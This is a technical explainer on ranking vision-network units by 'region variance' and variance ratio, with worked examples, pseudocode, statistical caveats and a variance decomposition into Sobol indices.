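# Finding the units that respond to an image region by varying only that region and measuring activation variance

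## What is the method, and what question does it answer?

A vision network computes thousands or even millions of intermediate numbers as it turns a picture into an answer, such as a label or a move in a game. Researchers often want to know which of these numbers depend on one part of the picture. A direct way to find out is to change only that part, run the network on each version, and rank the numbers by how much they vary across the versions.

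Suppose an image shows a maze from above, with a piece of cheese in one square. A researcher makes copies in which that square holds a key, a gem, or only floor, and leaves every pixel outside the square unchanged. The researcher runs all the copies through a network that has learned to play the maze and records the network's internal numbers. Many of them are the same for every copy, some change slightly, and a few change a lot (high for the gem, say, and near zero for everything else). The researcher is looking for those few, and repeats the test in other mazes to check them, since a number might change a lot in this maze only because of a wall next to the square.

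The literature has no settled terms for the parts of this procedure, so this report uses its own. The square is the *region*, whatever goes into it is a *filling*, and the rest of the picture is the *surroundings*. *Region variance* is the variance of a unit's activation across fillings with the surroundings held fixed, averaged over several surroundings.

### Units, channels and receptive fields

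Most of the networks in this work are convolutional, which means they slide filters, small squares of weights, over a grid. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights, adds up the results and usually replaces a negative total with zero. The totals from all positions form a new grid called a *channel*, or "feature map" in many papers. Applying a full set of filters this way makes up one *layer*. The next layer's filters slide over the channels of the previous layer, so after a few layers the values are only indirectly related to the raw pixels.

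For example, the network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as input. The first layer has 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, which move 2 pixels at a time. Pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, leaving 96 channels of 55 by 55 numbers. Seven more layers follow.

A *unit* is a slot in the network that holds one of these numbers, computed anew for every picture, and its *activation* is the number it holds for a given picture. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) treats every activation as a function of the original picture, however deep in the network the unit is. The region method needs only this view, because the researcher changes pixels and reads the activation, and can ignore the steps in between.

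"Unit" can also mean a whole channel summarized as one number, such as the average over its positions. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a layer with 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, which has 32,768 units if each number counts separately and 128 if each channel does. When they placed the cheese at different spots in the same maze, the positive values in one channel moved with it. The choice of unit matters here because individual numbers change a great deal as the positive values move, while the channel's average may hardly change. Moving the cheese also changes two squares of the maze, the one it leaves and the one it lands on, so swapping objects in a single square is a cleaner experiment.

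A unit's *receptive field* is the set of pixels that can affect it. In the first layer, this is the patch under the filter. It grows with depth because each later filter combines outputs that already depend on multiple pixels. In one of the networks tested in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, 2009), the pooled units had receptive fields of 11 by 11 pixels in the first layer and 31 by 31 in the second. According to *BubbLeNet* (2015), a much deeper unit can depend on almost every pixel, in a highly non-linear way.

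Receptive fields can rule out some units without an experiment. If the region lies wholly outside a unit's receptive field, the unit's region variance is exactly zero, and any other result means there is a bug in the code. In the first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network, a region 20 pixels square overlaps each filter at only 13 × 13 = 169 of about 12,000 positions, so receptive fields rule out nearly all the units. In the last layers, they may rule out none. A region that overlaps a unit's receptive field could affect the unit, but we have to measure whether it does.

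### What "the unit encodes the region" can mean

Saying that a unit near the top of the ranking "encodes" the region can mean at least three different things, and people switch between them without noticing.

The most modest claim is that the unit *responds* to the region, meaning that its activation changes when the region's content changes. The method tests this directly. Every pixel outside the region stays the same, and a trained network in normal use gives the same activations for the same input, so any difference between two runs must come from the region. This is fairly secure causal evidence for the fillings and surroundings that the researcher tried, but it doesn't show how the unit affects the rest of the network.

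A stronger claim is that someone could read the region's content from the activation. Suppose a unit adds up the brightness of the whole image. It responds every time a dark key in the region is swapped for a bright gem. But you can't tell from an activation of 0.7 on an unseen maze whether the region contains a gem or the walls are just a lighter grey. A careful version of the method therefore also measures how much the activation varies when the surroundings change and the region's content stays the same.

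A readability test on natural photographs, usually a small classifier trained on the activations, can also pick out units that don't respond to the region. The parts of a scene tend to occur together in ordinary photographs. For example, a cow usually has grass under it, so a unit whose receptive field covers only the bottom edge of the picture could support a decent guess about whether there is a cow in the middle, though no change to the middle would affect its activation. Units that follow the background do exist. Zeiler and Fergus describe a channel in their network's fifth layer whose strongest image patches seemed to have little in common, until a visualisation showed that the channel was responding to the grass behind the objects. Varying only the region avoids mistaking a response to the grass for a response to the cow, because it breaks the link between the two.

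The strongest claim is that the network *uses* the unit for that content when computing its answer. A unit's activation can vary widely and still have little effect, for instance because the next layer multiplies it by weights close to zero. To test for use, a researcher has to change the activation itself. *PatchLens* (2026), a plain account of such techniques for language models, distinguishes reading internal state from intervening on it. In its example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenter copies one internal activation from that run into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checks whether the answer shifts away from "Rome". In the maze, the same experiment would keep the cheese in the picture and give one unit the value it took when the square held a gem. This kind of intervention is usually called activation patching or activation resampling.

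*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a score that compares the effect of the copied activation with the whole gap between the two runs. A value near 1 means the copy restored most of the original behaviour, and a value near 0 means it restored very little. The score still gives only a partial answer, because a unit with a high score may not be the only cause and one with a low score may still be relevant.

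The part of an image that a channel responds to can differ from the part that matters most to the network's label. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a car and found that the strongest channel in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, while the network's confidence in the correct label depended most on the wheel. This is a single photograph, and the label draws on many channels, so the result doesn't show that the network ignored the text channel.

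### Starting from the unit instead

Two better-known techniques start with a unit and look for the part or kind of image associated with it. One is gradient-based attribution, which scores each pixel by the derivative of a unit's activation, or of a class score, with respect to that pixel. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) explains that, for class scores, this amounts to replacing the network near one picture with a linear approximation *wᵀI + b* and using the weights *w* as the scores. The method needs only one picture, but a derivative describes the effect of very small changes, not of larger ones such as replacing a key with a gem.

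Feature visualisation makes or selects images that strongly activate a unit. It often does this by adjusting an image step by step to increase the activation, which Lee (2022) describes in lecture slides as an optimisation problem for each unit. Such an image gives a rough idea of what activates the unit, but *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) argues that this account is very incomplete because it omits all the changes that don't affect the activation.

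### Where the idea comes from

Physiologists have long recorded cells while changing one part of a stimulus, and they have long used the term "receptive field". According to *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, Sherrington introduced the term for the area of skin where a touch could set off a reflex, and Hartline applied it to vision, for the area of the retina that must receive light before a given nerve cell fires. Kuffler then found that these areas have concentric zones, some responding to light going on and others to light going off. Hubel and Wiesel later found cells in the visual cortex that are tuned to orientation.

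Later experiments on faces are much more like the maze example. Freiwald and colleagues built cartoon faces from seven parts, with 19 adjustable parameters. According to *A mixture of sparse coding models explaining properties of face neurons*, three of these reshape the whole face, and the other sixteen (such as iris size, mouth width and eyebrow slant) each change only one part. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* later showed the same kind of cartoons to artificial networks and counted how many of the 19 parameters each unit's response varied with.

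The closest match in physiology is probably *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*. The experimenters swapped the eyes, mouth, head and body between realistic pictures of different monkeys and recorded from brain areas thought to represent facial identity. To their surprise, most of the neurons responded to individual parts and had very little sensitivity to particular combinations.

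In machine learning, the usual starting point is the 2009 study by Goodfellow and colleagues, which Quiroga and colleagues credit with the first measure of invariance inside a network rather than at its output. Goodfellow's team set each unit's threshold so that about 1% of random inputs pushed the unit past it. They then found inputs that activated the unit strongly, altered them in a controlled way, and counted how often the unit still crossed its threshold. With striped test patterns, for example, they shifted the stripes but kept the width and angle that activated the unit most. The score is the fraction of altered inputs that cross the threshold divided by the fraction of random inputs that do. Their best single-layer network scored 32.41, so on average its units crossed their thresholds for about a third of the altered inputs.

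That approach also changes one thing at a time, but its changes (shifts, rotations, the next few frames of a video) affect the whole input, and its score counts threshold crossings, so it misses any variation that stays on one side of the threshold. Quiroga and colleagues later proposed a measure based on variance, again for whole-image transformations. They were looking for units whose activation stays steady, which rank lowest by variance.

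The region version appears to have no single source and no standard name, though parts of it appear separately in papers with other aims. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) calls the wider family "Input Modification methods" and gives Zeiler and Fergus's grey square as its main example. It also mentions that Zhou and colleagues replaced the grey with a patch of random pixels, which is slightly closer to trying many fillings. But these experiments mostly work in the opposite direction, starting with a unit and looking for the regions that affect it. *When was that made?* (2016), a study of how networks date cars and clothes, took one unit at a time and moved an 11-by-11-pixel blocker through about 5,500 positions to map where in the picture the unit's activation came from.

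Zeiler and Fergus ran one experiment that starts from a chosen region and measures how a layer responds, keeping the region fixed while its surroundings vary. They covered the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in photographs of five dogs and checked whether a layer's activations changed in the same direction each time. In the fifth layer, the changes were more consistent for eyes and noses than for random patches. However, the experiment uses only one replacement for the region, plain grey, and gives a single score for the whole layer.

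The ranking step appears in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), which has nearly the same aim of finding "region-specific channels". It compares each street scene that has a pedestrian on the left with its mirror image and ranks channels by the average drop in activation. But mirroring changes the whole picture, so a channel could rank highly because of something other than the pedestrian.

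Ranking by variance comes from research on autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) fixed one property of a scene, varied all the others, and picked the number in the code with the *smallest* variance, after adjusting for scale. In *Relevance Factor VAE*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead varied one property, fixed the rest, and picked the number with the largest variance. On a set of computer-generated faces, this version separated the models better. Five models all scored 99.8% or better with one property fixed, but their scores ranged from 92.8% to 99.6% with one property varied. The region method uses the same statistic, but it varies one region of the image instead of a property such as lighting or head angle, which alters pixels all over the image.

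The nearest thing to an explicit forerunner is an experiment in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* (Aubry and Russell, 2015). They drew a square of one colour in the centre of a background of another colour, ran through the combinations, and split the variance of a layer's activations into a share for the square, a share for the background and a remainder that neither colour explains by itself. In the last hidden layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, the square accounted for 19.2%, the background for 39.9% and the remainder for 40.8%. The background's larger share is not very surprising, since it covered at least as much of the picture as the square did. The large remainder means that the effect of the square's colour depended heavily on the colour around it, so a researcher who tried only one background could have been misled. Aubry and Russell added up the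 variance over all the units in a layer because they wanted to compare layers and networks, but keeping the units separate would have let them rank the units by how much each responded to the square.

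## How is it carried out, step by step?

The researcher first defines the region as a set of pixel coordinates, which stays the same throughout the experiment. The researcher then collects *m* fillings with the exact size and shape of the region, and *n* pictures to serve as surroundings. The pictures can have anything inside the region, because a filling will cover it. Pasting every filling into every picture gives *n* × *m* test images. For instance, 4 objects and 50 mazes with an open square in the same place make 200 images.

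Building every combination of filling and surroundings is safer than pairing them at random. If the gem appeared mostly in mazes with pale walls, a unit that follows wall colour would look as if it responded to the gem. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, dealt with a similar problem in a driving network that takes a camera image, an intended route (left, right or straight on) and the car's recent motion. These inputs tend to be correlated on real roads, since a car about to turn left is usually slowing down at a junction. So they ran each of 9,000 images with the same three routes and two motion histories, 54,000 runs in all, and split the variance of the network's internal features among the three inputs. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variance by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. Their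 study has the same crossed design, although it varied whole inputs rather than parts of one image.

The pixels outside the region have to stay exactly the same, but it's easy to change them by accident. Resizing an image after pasting blends the edge of the region into its neighbours, and saving it as a JPEG can alter nearby pixels too. Image-editing models are riskier. Gagvani and colleagues used one to change traffic lights and to add stop signs and pedestrians in street scenes, and in one failed edit the model warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. A researcher who wants realistic fillings from such a model can copy the original pixels back over everything outside the region, though this may leave a visible seam.

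The researcher then runs every image through the network in its normal test mode, with any random dropout switched off, and records the activations. Each unit gets its own table, with one row per surroundings and one column per filling. The entry *a(r, s)* is the unit's activation with filling *r* in surroundings *s*. Two numbers summarise the table:

region variance = (1/*n*) Σₛ Varᵣ *a(r, s)*

surroundings variance = (1/*m*) Σᵣ Varₛ *a(r, s)*

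To get the region variance, the researcher takes the variance along each row and averages over the rows. To get the *surroundings variance*, they take the variance down each column and average over the columns. Var is the sample variance, the sum of squared deviations from the mean divided by one less than the number of values. The researcher then divides the region variance by the surroundings variance to get the *variance ratio* and ranks the units by it, highest first.

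### Three units worked by hand

Here are three made-up units, with two surroundings and four fillings.

| Unit | Activations in surroundings 1 | Activations in surroundings 2 | Region variance | Surroundings variance | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 6.67 | 0.5 | 13.3 |
| B | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| C | 100, 104, 108, 112 | 200, 204, 208, 212 | 26.7 | 5,000 | 0.005 |

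For unit A, the first row has a mean of 3. The squared deviations are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20, so the sample variance is 20/3, or about 6.67. The second row has the same variance. The two numbers in each column differ by 1, so each column has a sample variance of 0.5.

Unit B does not respond to the region at all, and both methods rank it last. Region variance ranks C first by a factor of four, while the ratio ranks A first by a factor of 2,500.

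One reason to prefer the ratio is that a unit's scale is often arbitrary. In a network that replaces negative totals with zero, multiplying all the weights going into a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights coming out by 10 would leave the network's output unchanged. The unit's region variance and surroundings variance would both increase a hundredfold, so their ratio would stay the same.

Besides removing scale, the ratio lowers the rank of units that respond strongly to the surroundings. Unit C's activation goes up by 4 with each filling, in both surroundings, so its response to the region is larger than A's and just as regular. C ranks low because switching the surroundings moves its activation by 100, which makes it impossible to tell the region's content from C's activation without knowing the surroundings. Keeping every unit whose region variance is above zero gives a complete list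 of responding units. The ratio is better for finding units that respond to the region and not much else.

Taking the variance of all eight numbers at once, without separating rows and columns, mixes the variation due to the region with the variation between pictures. For the three units above, the pooled variances are 6 for A, 114 for B and 2,880 for C, so B, which doesn't respond to the region at all, scores well above A. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, in *Measuring (in)variances in Convolutional Networks*, considered pooling for rotated images and called it naive because it mixes the two sources of variation.

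### Running it on a whole network

The method takes *n* × *m* forward passes, however many units the researcher wants to rank, because each pass computes every activation in the network. Storage can be the bigger problem. Storing ten million activations for each of 1,000 test images would take 40 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The maze layer that Mini and colleagues studied produces only 32,768 numbers per image, so 200 images take about 26 megabytes.

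There is a way to compute a variance without keeping the values. For each unit, the program stores a count *k*, a running mean *M* and a running sum of squared deviations *S*. When a new activation *x* arrives, the program does the following:

1. Add 1 to *k*.
2. Set *d* = *x* − *M*, using the old mean.
3. Add *d/k* to *M*.
4. Add *d* × (*x* − *M*) to *S*, using the new mean.

In Welford's method, the variance after *k* values is *S*/(*k* − 1). For the first row of unit A (0, 2, 4, 6), the running mean goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and *S* goes 0, 2, 8, 20, so the variance is 20/3, as before.

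A more familiar shortcut keeps the sum of the values and the sum of their squares, then computes the variance from them at the end. It can be badly wrong when a unit varies a little around a large value, because it subtracts two huge and nearly equal numbers. For the numbers 4, 7, 13 and 16 with a billion added to each, the true variance is 30, but the shortcut gives about −171 in double-precision arithmetic. Activations rarely get that large, but networks usually run at much lower precision, so the error appears at much smaller values.

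Put together, the procedure looks like this, where each "tracker" holds a count, a mean and a sum for every unit:

```
total = 0 for every unit
for each filling j: column[j] = new tracker

for each surroundings i:
    row = new tracker
    for each filling j:
        image = surroundings i with filling j pasted into the region
        a = activations of all units on image
        row.add(a)
        column[j].add(a)
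    total = total + row.variance()

region_variance       = total / n
surroundings_variance = average of column[j].variance() over j
remove units that are inactive on all or nearly all images
ratio = region_variance / surroundings_variance
sort the units in each layer by ratio, highest first
```

This version goes through the images once but needs a separate tracker for each filling. With 20 fillings and 50 surroundings, it stores about 40 numbers per unit instead of 1,000. Quiroga and colleagues go through the table once by row and once by column, which needs less memory but runs the network twice on every image. Either way, the time grows in proportion to *n* × *m* × the number of units. They point out that the images in a batch have to fit in memory together. With ten million activations per image, a batch of 512 images takes about 20 gigabytes and a batch of 8 takes 320 megabytes.

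The table doesn't have to be enormous. Quiroga and colleagues computed their version of the ratio on a table of 2,304 pictures by 2,304 transformations and on smaller tables. The ratio from a 24 by 24 table differed from the largest table's by at most 10.6%, and the ratio from a 385 by 385 table by at most 1.5%. They mostly report averages over whole layers, so the ratio for a single unit is probably noisier.

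### The formal precedent

The two variances and the ratio come from work on invariance by Quiroga and colleagues, who arrange each unit's activations in a table with one row per picture (a "sample") and one column per transformation. They average the variance within each row to get the Transformation Variance and the variance within each column to get the Sample Variance, then divide the first by the second to get the Normalized Variance. These correspond to region variance, surroundings variance and the variance ratio, with pictures in place of surroundings and transformations in place of fillings.

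However, they tested only whole-image transformations on handwritten digits and small colour photographs: 25 rotations, 25 ways of stretching or shrinking the image, and 25 shifts of up to 15% of its size. Their definitions allow any finite set of transformations, including pasting different fillings into a region, so the mathematics carries over unchanged. Quiroga also maintains a PyTorch library, described in tmeasures' *Transformational Measures*, that can compute the measures for single neurons or whole channels. Its examples use rotations, so a researcher would need to replace these with a function that pastes fillings.

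There is some evidence that the ratio measures what it should. In the earlier paper, Quiroga and colleagues trained four kinds of network on two sets of images, once with randomly rotated training images and once without. Training on rotated images should make a network less sensitive to rotation, and the networks trained this way had a lower average ratio in all eight comparisons (for example, 0.34 against 0.65 for a simple network on the photographs). In a similar test in the later paper, the older threshold-based score from Goodfellow's team often showed the opposite of what was expected.

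The same experiments show that the ratio depends on which pictures go into the table. Quiroga and colleagues also computed it separately for each class of picture, such as all the 3s among the digits, and averaged the results. Pictures of one class resemble each other more, so the Sample Variance fell and the ratio rose, from 0.47 to 0.77 in one of the networks trained on rotated digits. In the region method, likewise, a unit's ratio will look high if the surroundings are nearly alike, so ratios from two experiments are comparable only if the surroundings varied about as much in both.

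Division also fails when the surroundings variance is zero. If both variances are zero, the unit is dead, meaning it gives the same activation for every image, and Quiroga and colleagues set its ratio to 1 as a compromise. If only the denominator, their Sample Variance, is zero, they set the ratio to infinity and treat it as a sign of anomalous behaviour. This can happen at the edge of a picture with a black background, where a unit's input is entirely black until someone shifts or enlarges the object.

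Neither convention suits the region method well. Quiroga's team was looking for low ratios, so a value of 1 keeps dead units away from the ones it wanted. In a search for high ratios, the same value would rank a dead unit above unit C. It is better to remove dead units before ranking. Nearly dead units can also rank too high, because a unit that is zero on all but one image in the table has a ratio of exactly 1, whatever the table's size. (For an activation of 1, the variance is 1/*m* in its row and 1/*n* in its column, and averaging over all rows or all columns gives 1/*nm*.) A unit whose activations are pure noise also has a ratio near 1. A minimum activity level fixes this. When Gagvani and colleagues grouped their driving network's features, they kept only those active in between 0.5% and 50% of scenes, which left 258 out of 384.

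An infinite ratio, however, is often normal. If a first-layer unit's filter lies wholly inside the region, the surroundings cannot affect the unit, so its surroundings variance is exactly zero. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, a region 20 pixels square would contain the whole filter at about 49 positions, so with 96 channels, about 4,700 units would tie at infinity. These units respond only to the region, but this is due to their position. To keep them from crowding the ranking, the researcher can rank each layer separately and use region variance to break ties. Another option is to score each unit by region variance divided by the sum of both variances, which gives the same order as the ratio but stays between 0 and 1 (0.93 for A and 0.005 for C).

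It also makes sense to rank units within each layer when using raw region variance. Quiroga and colleagues found that their unnormalised variances were much lower in the convolutional layers than in the later, fully connected ones, and lower for digits than for photographs. Ranking the whole network by raw variance would mostly select units from the layers where variance is generally highest.

### Why not use a significance test?

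A standard tool for tables like these is a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which treats each column as a group and tests whether the group means differ by more than the scatter within the groups would produce. Quiroga and colleagues used it to test the null hypothesis that the transformation makes no difference. Because they were testing a huge number of units, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests to limit false positives. The test still rejected the hypothesis for almost every unit, so it was useless for telling the units apart.

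The arithmetic explains why. The test statistic is

*F* = *n* × (variance of the column means) / (average variance within columns)

The denominator of this fraction is the surroundings variance. In tables like those of units A, B and C, where a change of surroundings shifts the whole row by the same amount, the variance of the column means equals the region variance. *F* is then *n* times the variance ratio, which comes to 26.7 for A and 0.01 for C. The test therefore ranks units in the same order as the variance ratio, but *F* grows with the number of surroundings. With enough pictures, even a unit with a very slight response will pass.

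With too few pictures, even an excellent unit fails the significance test after correction for multiple comparisons. Unit A's score corresponds to a probability of about 0.004, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0004 for a layer of 128 channels. The test isn't needed to show that unit A responds to the region in these images, since nothing else changed within a row.

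Significance tests can be misleading when used to select units. Nasr and colleagues showed a network images of 1 to 30 dots or shapes, drawn in three styles, and looked for units that respond to the number of objects. They used a two-way ANOVA, which tests two factors and their interaction. A unit qualified if the number of objects had a significant effect (*p* < 0.01) while the drawing style and the interaction did not. Of 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) qualified. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with more images. The original test used seven images for each combination of number and style. With 20, the share of units that qualified fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. With the original images, 12.8% of the units qualified even in an untrained network with random weights.

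Zhang and Wu attribute this to the small number of images compared with the number of units. That can't fully explain it, since a threshold of 0.01 should let through only about 376 units by chance, not 3,601. The second half of the criterion is probably a bigger cause. It accepts a unit when the test finds no significant effect of drawing style, and with only seven images per combination, the test can easily miss a real but modest effect. With 80 images, the test detects the effect and the unit no longer qualifies. Someone looking for units specific to a region could make the same mistake by requiring that the surroundings have no significant effect. The variance ratio avoids this because it compares the sizes of the two effects, and adding images makes it more accurate without systematically raising or lowering it.

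### Activations with several peaks

Variance measures how far values lie from their mean, which suits values that cluster around one typical value. Many units instead have activations like zero for most objects and a high value for one or two, so hardly any activation is close to the mean. Quiroga and colleagues therefore offer a second family of measures, which replaces the variance of a row or column with the average distance between all pairs of values in it. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

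The effect of replacing the variance with an average pairwise distance depends on the distance used. With the squared difference, the average is twice the variance (using the version of the variance that divides by the number of values), so the ranking by ratio hardly changes. The unsquared difference gives less weight to a single extreme value. Suppose one unit gives 0, 0, 0, 8 for four fillings and another gives 0, 0, 6, 6. Their sample variances are 16 and 12, so the variance ranks the unit that picks out one object higher. Their average pairwise differences are both 3 (counting each value's zero distance from itself, as Quiroga's formula does). Neither measure is more correct. A researcher looking for a gem detector might prefer the variance, and one looking for a unit that separates valuable objects from worthless ones might prefer the unsquared difference.

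Pairwise distances also take more computing resources, because the program has to use the individual activations rather than running totals. Quiroga and colleagues save time by comparing only images in the same batch, which gives an approximation. If all the fillings for one picture fit into a single batch, the row calculation is exact.

With only two fillings, the choice is simpler because only the difference between the two activations matters. The variance of a pair is half the squared difference, so region variance counts a rise and a fall equally. Some related work keeps the sign of the change. Gagvani and colleagues average each feature's signed change over many edited scenes and divide by its standard deviation over ordinary scenes. A feature that goes up in half the scenes and down in the other half would score near zero by their measure and high by region variance. *Global Pooling,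 More than Meets the Eye* also uses signed differences to find channels that respond more strongly to the left or the right, but it uses absolute differences to find channels sensitive to position in general.

### Single positions or whole channels

In a convolutional layer, the researcher also has to decide whether a unit is a single position in a channel or the whole channel. Scoring every position separately keeps all the detail but produces a very long ranking, and its top entries may be neighbouring positions of the same channel. Scoring whole channels gives a much shorter list.

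There are two ways to get a channel's score, and they can give opposite answers. One is to average the channel's activations over its positions for each image, then compute the variance of that average. The other is to compute the variance at each position, then average the variances, as Quiroga's measures do.

Suppose the region covers four squares of a maze, the fillings put the cheese in each of them in turn, and one channel tracks the cheese. The channel has 16 by 16 positions, with a value of 8 at the position of the cheese and zero everywhere else. If the researcher averages over positions first, the average is 8/256, or about 0.03, for every filling, so the channel gets a region variance of zero although it tracks the cheese perfectly. If the researcher instead computes the variance at each position first, the four cheese positions each have the values 8, 0, 0, 0 in some order, with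 a sample variance of 16, and the other 252 positions have a variance of zero. Averaging these variances gives the channel a region variance of 4 × 16/256 = 0.25.

Mini and colleagues inspected the full activation grids by eye and found that 11 of the 128 channels in their maze network track the cheese. A ranking based on channel averages could have missed some of these channels, at least in experiments where only the cheese's position changes.

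But averages don't always lose an object's position. In one experiment in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, a small photograph was placed in one cell of an otherwise black grid, and networks were trained to identify the cell using only the average of each channel. They were right 100% of the time, even on a 7 by 7 grid. Randomly shuffling the order of the averages reduced accuracy on that grid to about 21%, because the information was in which channels were active. Networks that weren't trained for this task may do it less well. Still, averages can reveal a channel that responds more strongly to one part of the picture, though not one that responds equally to the object wherever it is.

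Once every position has a region variance and a surroundings variance, Quiroga and colleagues average each kind over the channel's positions and then divide the first average by the second. They average before dividing because the ratios at single positions "can vary wildly". Suppose a channel has two positions. One has a region variance of 4 and a surroundings variance of 2, a ratio of 2. The other's activation barely varies, with variances of 0.01 and 0.0001, but its ratio is 100. The average of the two ratios is 51, nearly all of it from the second position. Averaging the variances first gives 2.005/1.00005, or about 2. A single position with zero surroundings variance would make the average of the ratios infinite.

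Averaging over the whole channel can hide a strong response to a small region. Quiroga's team didn't have this problem because their transformations changed the whole picture. For example, 9 of a channel's 256 positions might respond to the region, each with a region variance of 10 and a surroundings variance of 1, while the other 247 have a region variance of 0 and the same surroundings variance of 1. The ratio for the channel is then 90/256, or 0.35, even though it is 10 at every position that responds. A channel that responds weakly everywhere could easily rank above it. Averaging only over positions whose receptive fields overlap the region fixes this. In late layers that may exclude very few positions, so it's safer to look at the map of variances for each high-ranking channel than to rely on the ratio alone.

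## What exactly does the variance measure?

Region variance is half the average squared difference between a unit's activations for two different fillings of the square in the same randomly chosen maze. For unit A in the earlier table, the possible differences within a row are 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 6. Their squares average 13.3, twice the region variance of 6.67, so a typical change of filling changes the activation by about √13.3, or 3.7.

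*Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) traces this half-squared-change formula to a 1999 estimator by Jansen. The estimator belongs to sensitivity analysis, which divides the variation in a model's output among the model's inputs. Here the model is the computation from the image to one unit's activation, and its two inputs are the filling *r* and the surroundings *s*.

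### Splitting the variance in two

Suppose the researcher draws *r* and *s* independently, so that every filling is equally likely to land in any surroundings. Write *μ* for the unit's average activation over all the images, and *A(s)* for its average over the fillings in surroundings *s*, which is a row mean in the table. The distance of any activation from *μ* is then the sum of two steps:

*a(r, s)* − *μ* = [*a(r, s)* − *A(s)*] + [*A(s)* − *μ*]

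Now square both sides and average over *r* and *s*. The left side becomes Var(*a*). On the right, the cross term vanishes, because within a row the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero. This leaves the law of total variance:

Var(*a*) = Eₛ[Varᵣ(*a*)] + Varₛ(Eᵣ[*a*])

The first term is the region variance and the second is the variance of the row means. They add up exactly to the total variance if we compute each variance by dividing by the number of values, not by one less as in the earlier table. We use this convention in the rest of this section, except when estimating from a sample. Unit A's region variance is then 5, and its row means of 3 and 4 have a variance of 0.25. The sum is 5.25, the variance of all eight numbers.

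The region variance divided by Var(*a*) is the region's *total-effect Sobol index*, or total index. It is the average share of the unit's variance that remains when the surroundings are fixed, which is 95% for unit A and 0.8% for unit C. According to Hoyt and Owen, Sobol introduced the first indices of this kind in the early 1990s, and Homma and Saltelli first used the total index in 1996.

### The region alone and in combination

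The word "total" matters because the index combines two different things. Any unit's activation can be written as

*a(r, s)* = *μ* + *f(r)* + *g(s)* + *h(r, s)*

Here *f(r)* is the filling's own effect: how far the average activation with filling *r*, taken over all surroundings, lies from *μ*. Likewise, *g(s)* is the effect of the surroundings. Whatever remains is the *interaction*, *h(r, s)*, which is non-zero when the same filling has different effects in different surroundings. If *r* and *s* are independent, these three parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

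Var(*a*) = *V*ᵣ + *V*ₛ + *V*ᵣₛ

The *first-order index*, *V*ᵣ/Var(*a*), measures the region's effect alone. Within a row of the table, *μ* and *g(s)* stay constant, so only the filling's own effect and the interaction vary. Therefore

region variance = *V*ᵣ + *V*ᵣₛ

surroundings variance = *V*ₛ + *V*ᵣₛ

In Aubry and Russell's experiment with coloured squares, the square accounts for 19.2% of the variance on its own (the first-order index) and about 60% when the interaction is included (the total index).

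The difference is clearest in a tiny example. Let *r* be +1 for a light object and −1 for a dark one, and let *s* be +1 for light walls and −1 for dark ones. Here are three possible units:

| Activation | Total variance | Region variance | First-order index | Total index | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* + *s* | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| *r* × *s* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *r* if *s* = +1, otherwise 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

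The first unit adds up brightness. An activation of 2 means that the object is light, −2 means that it is dark, and 0 could mean either. The second unit compares the object with the walls. Its activation is +1 when they match and −1 when they don't, so by itself it gives no information about whether the object is light or dark. Yet the two units have the same region variance and the same variance ratio, and the total index is higher for the second unit. Without estimating *V*ᵣ and *V*ᵣₛ separately, the method can't distinguish a unit that carries the region's content from one that only compares the region with its surroundings.

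The variance ratio penalises interaction to some extent, since *V*ᵣₛ appears in both its numerator and its denominator. A unit with no interaction, a *V*ᵣ of 3 and a *V*ₛ of 1 has a ratio of 3 and a total index of 0.75. The comparison unit has a ratio of 1 and a total index of 1, so the two scores rank these units in opposite orders. The ratio seems the better choice for finding units that carry the region's content.

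Even a first-order index of zero doesn't prove that a unit carries no information about the region's content. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 for bare floor and either +1 or −1 for a gem, depending on the walls. Its average is 0 in both cases, so its first-order index is zero, but a non-zero activation still means there is a gem.

### Gating, and why one set of surroundings is not enough

The third unit in the table is *gated*, which means that the surroundings switch its response to the region on or off. A network can produce gating just by replacing negative totals with zero. This turns *r* + *s* into a unit that gives 2 when the object and walls are both light and 0 otherwise. The sum has no interaction, but in the new unit the interaction makes up a third of the variance.

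A researcher who tests a gated unit in only one set of surroundings may miss it completely. Take a unit with these two rows:

- surroundings 1: 0, 0, 0, 0
- surroundings 2: 0, 4, 0, 4

In the first surroundings, the unit appears not to respond to the region. In the second, its variance is 4, so its region variance averaged over both is 2. Its total variance of 3 splits equally among the region alone, the surroundings alone and the interaction.

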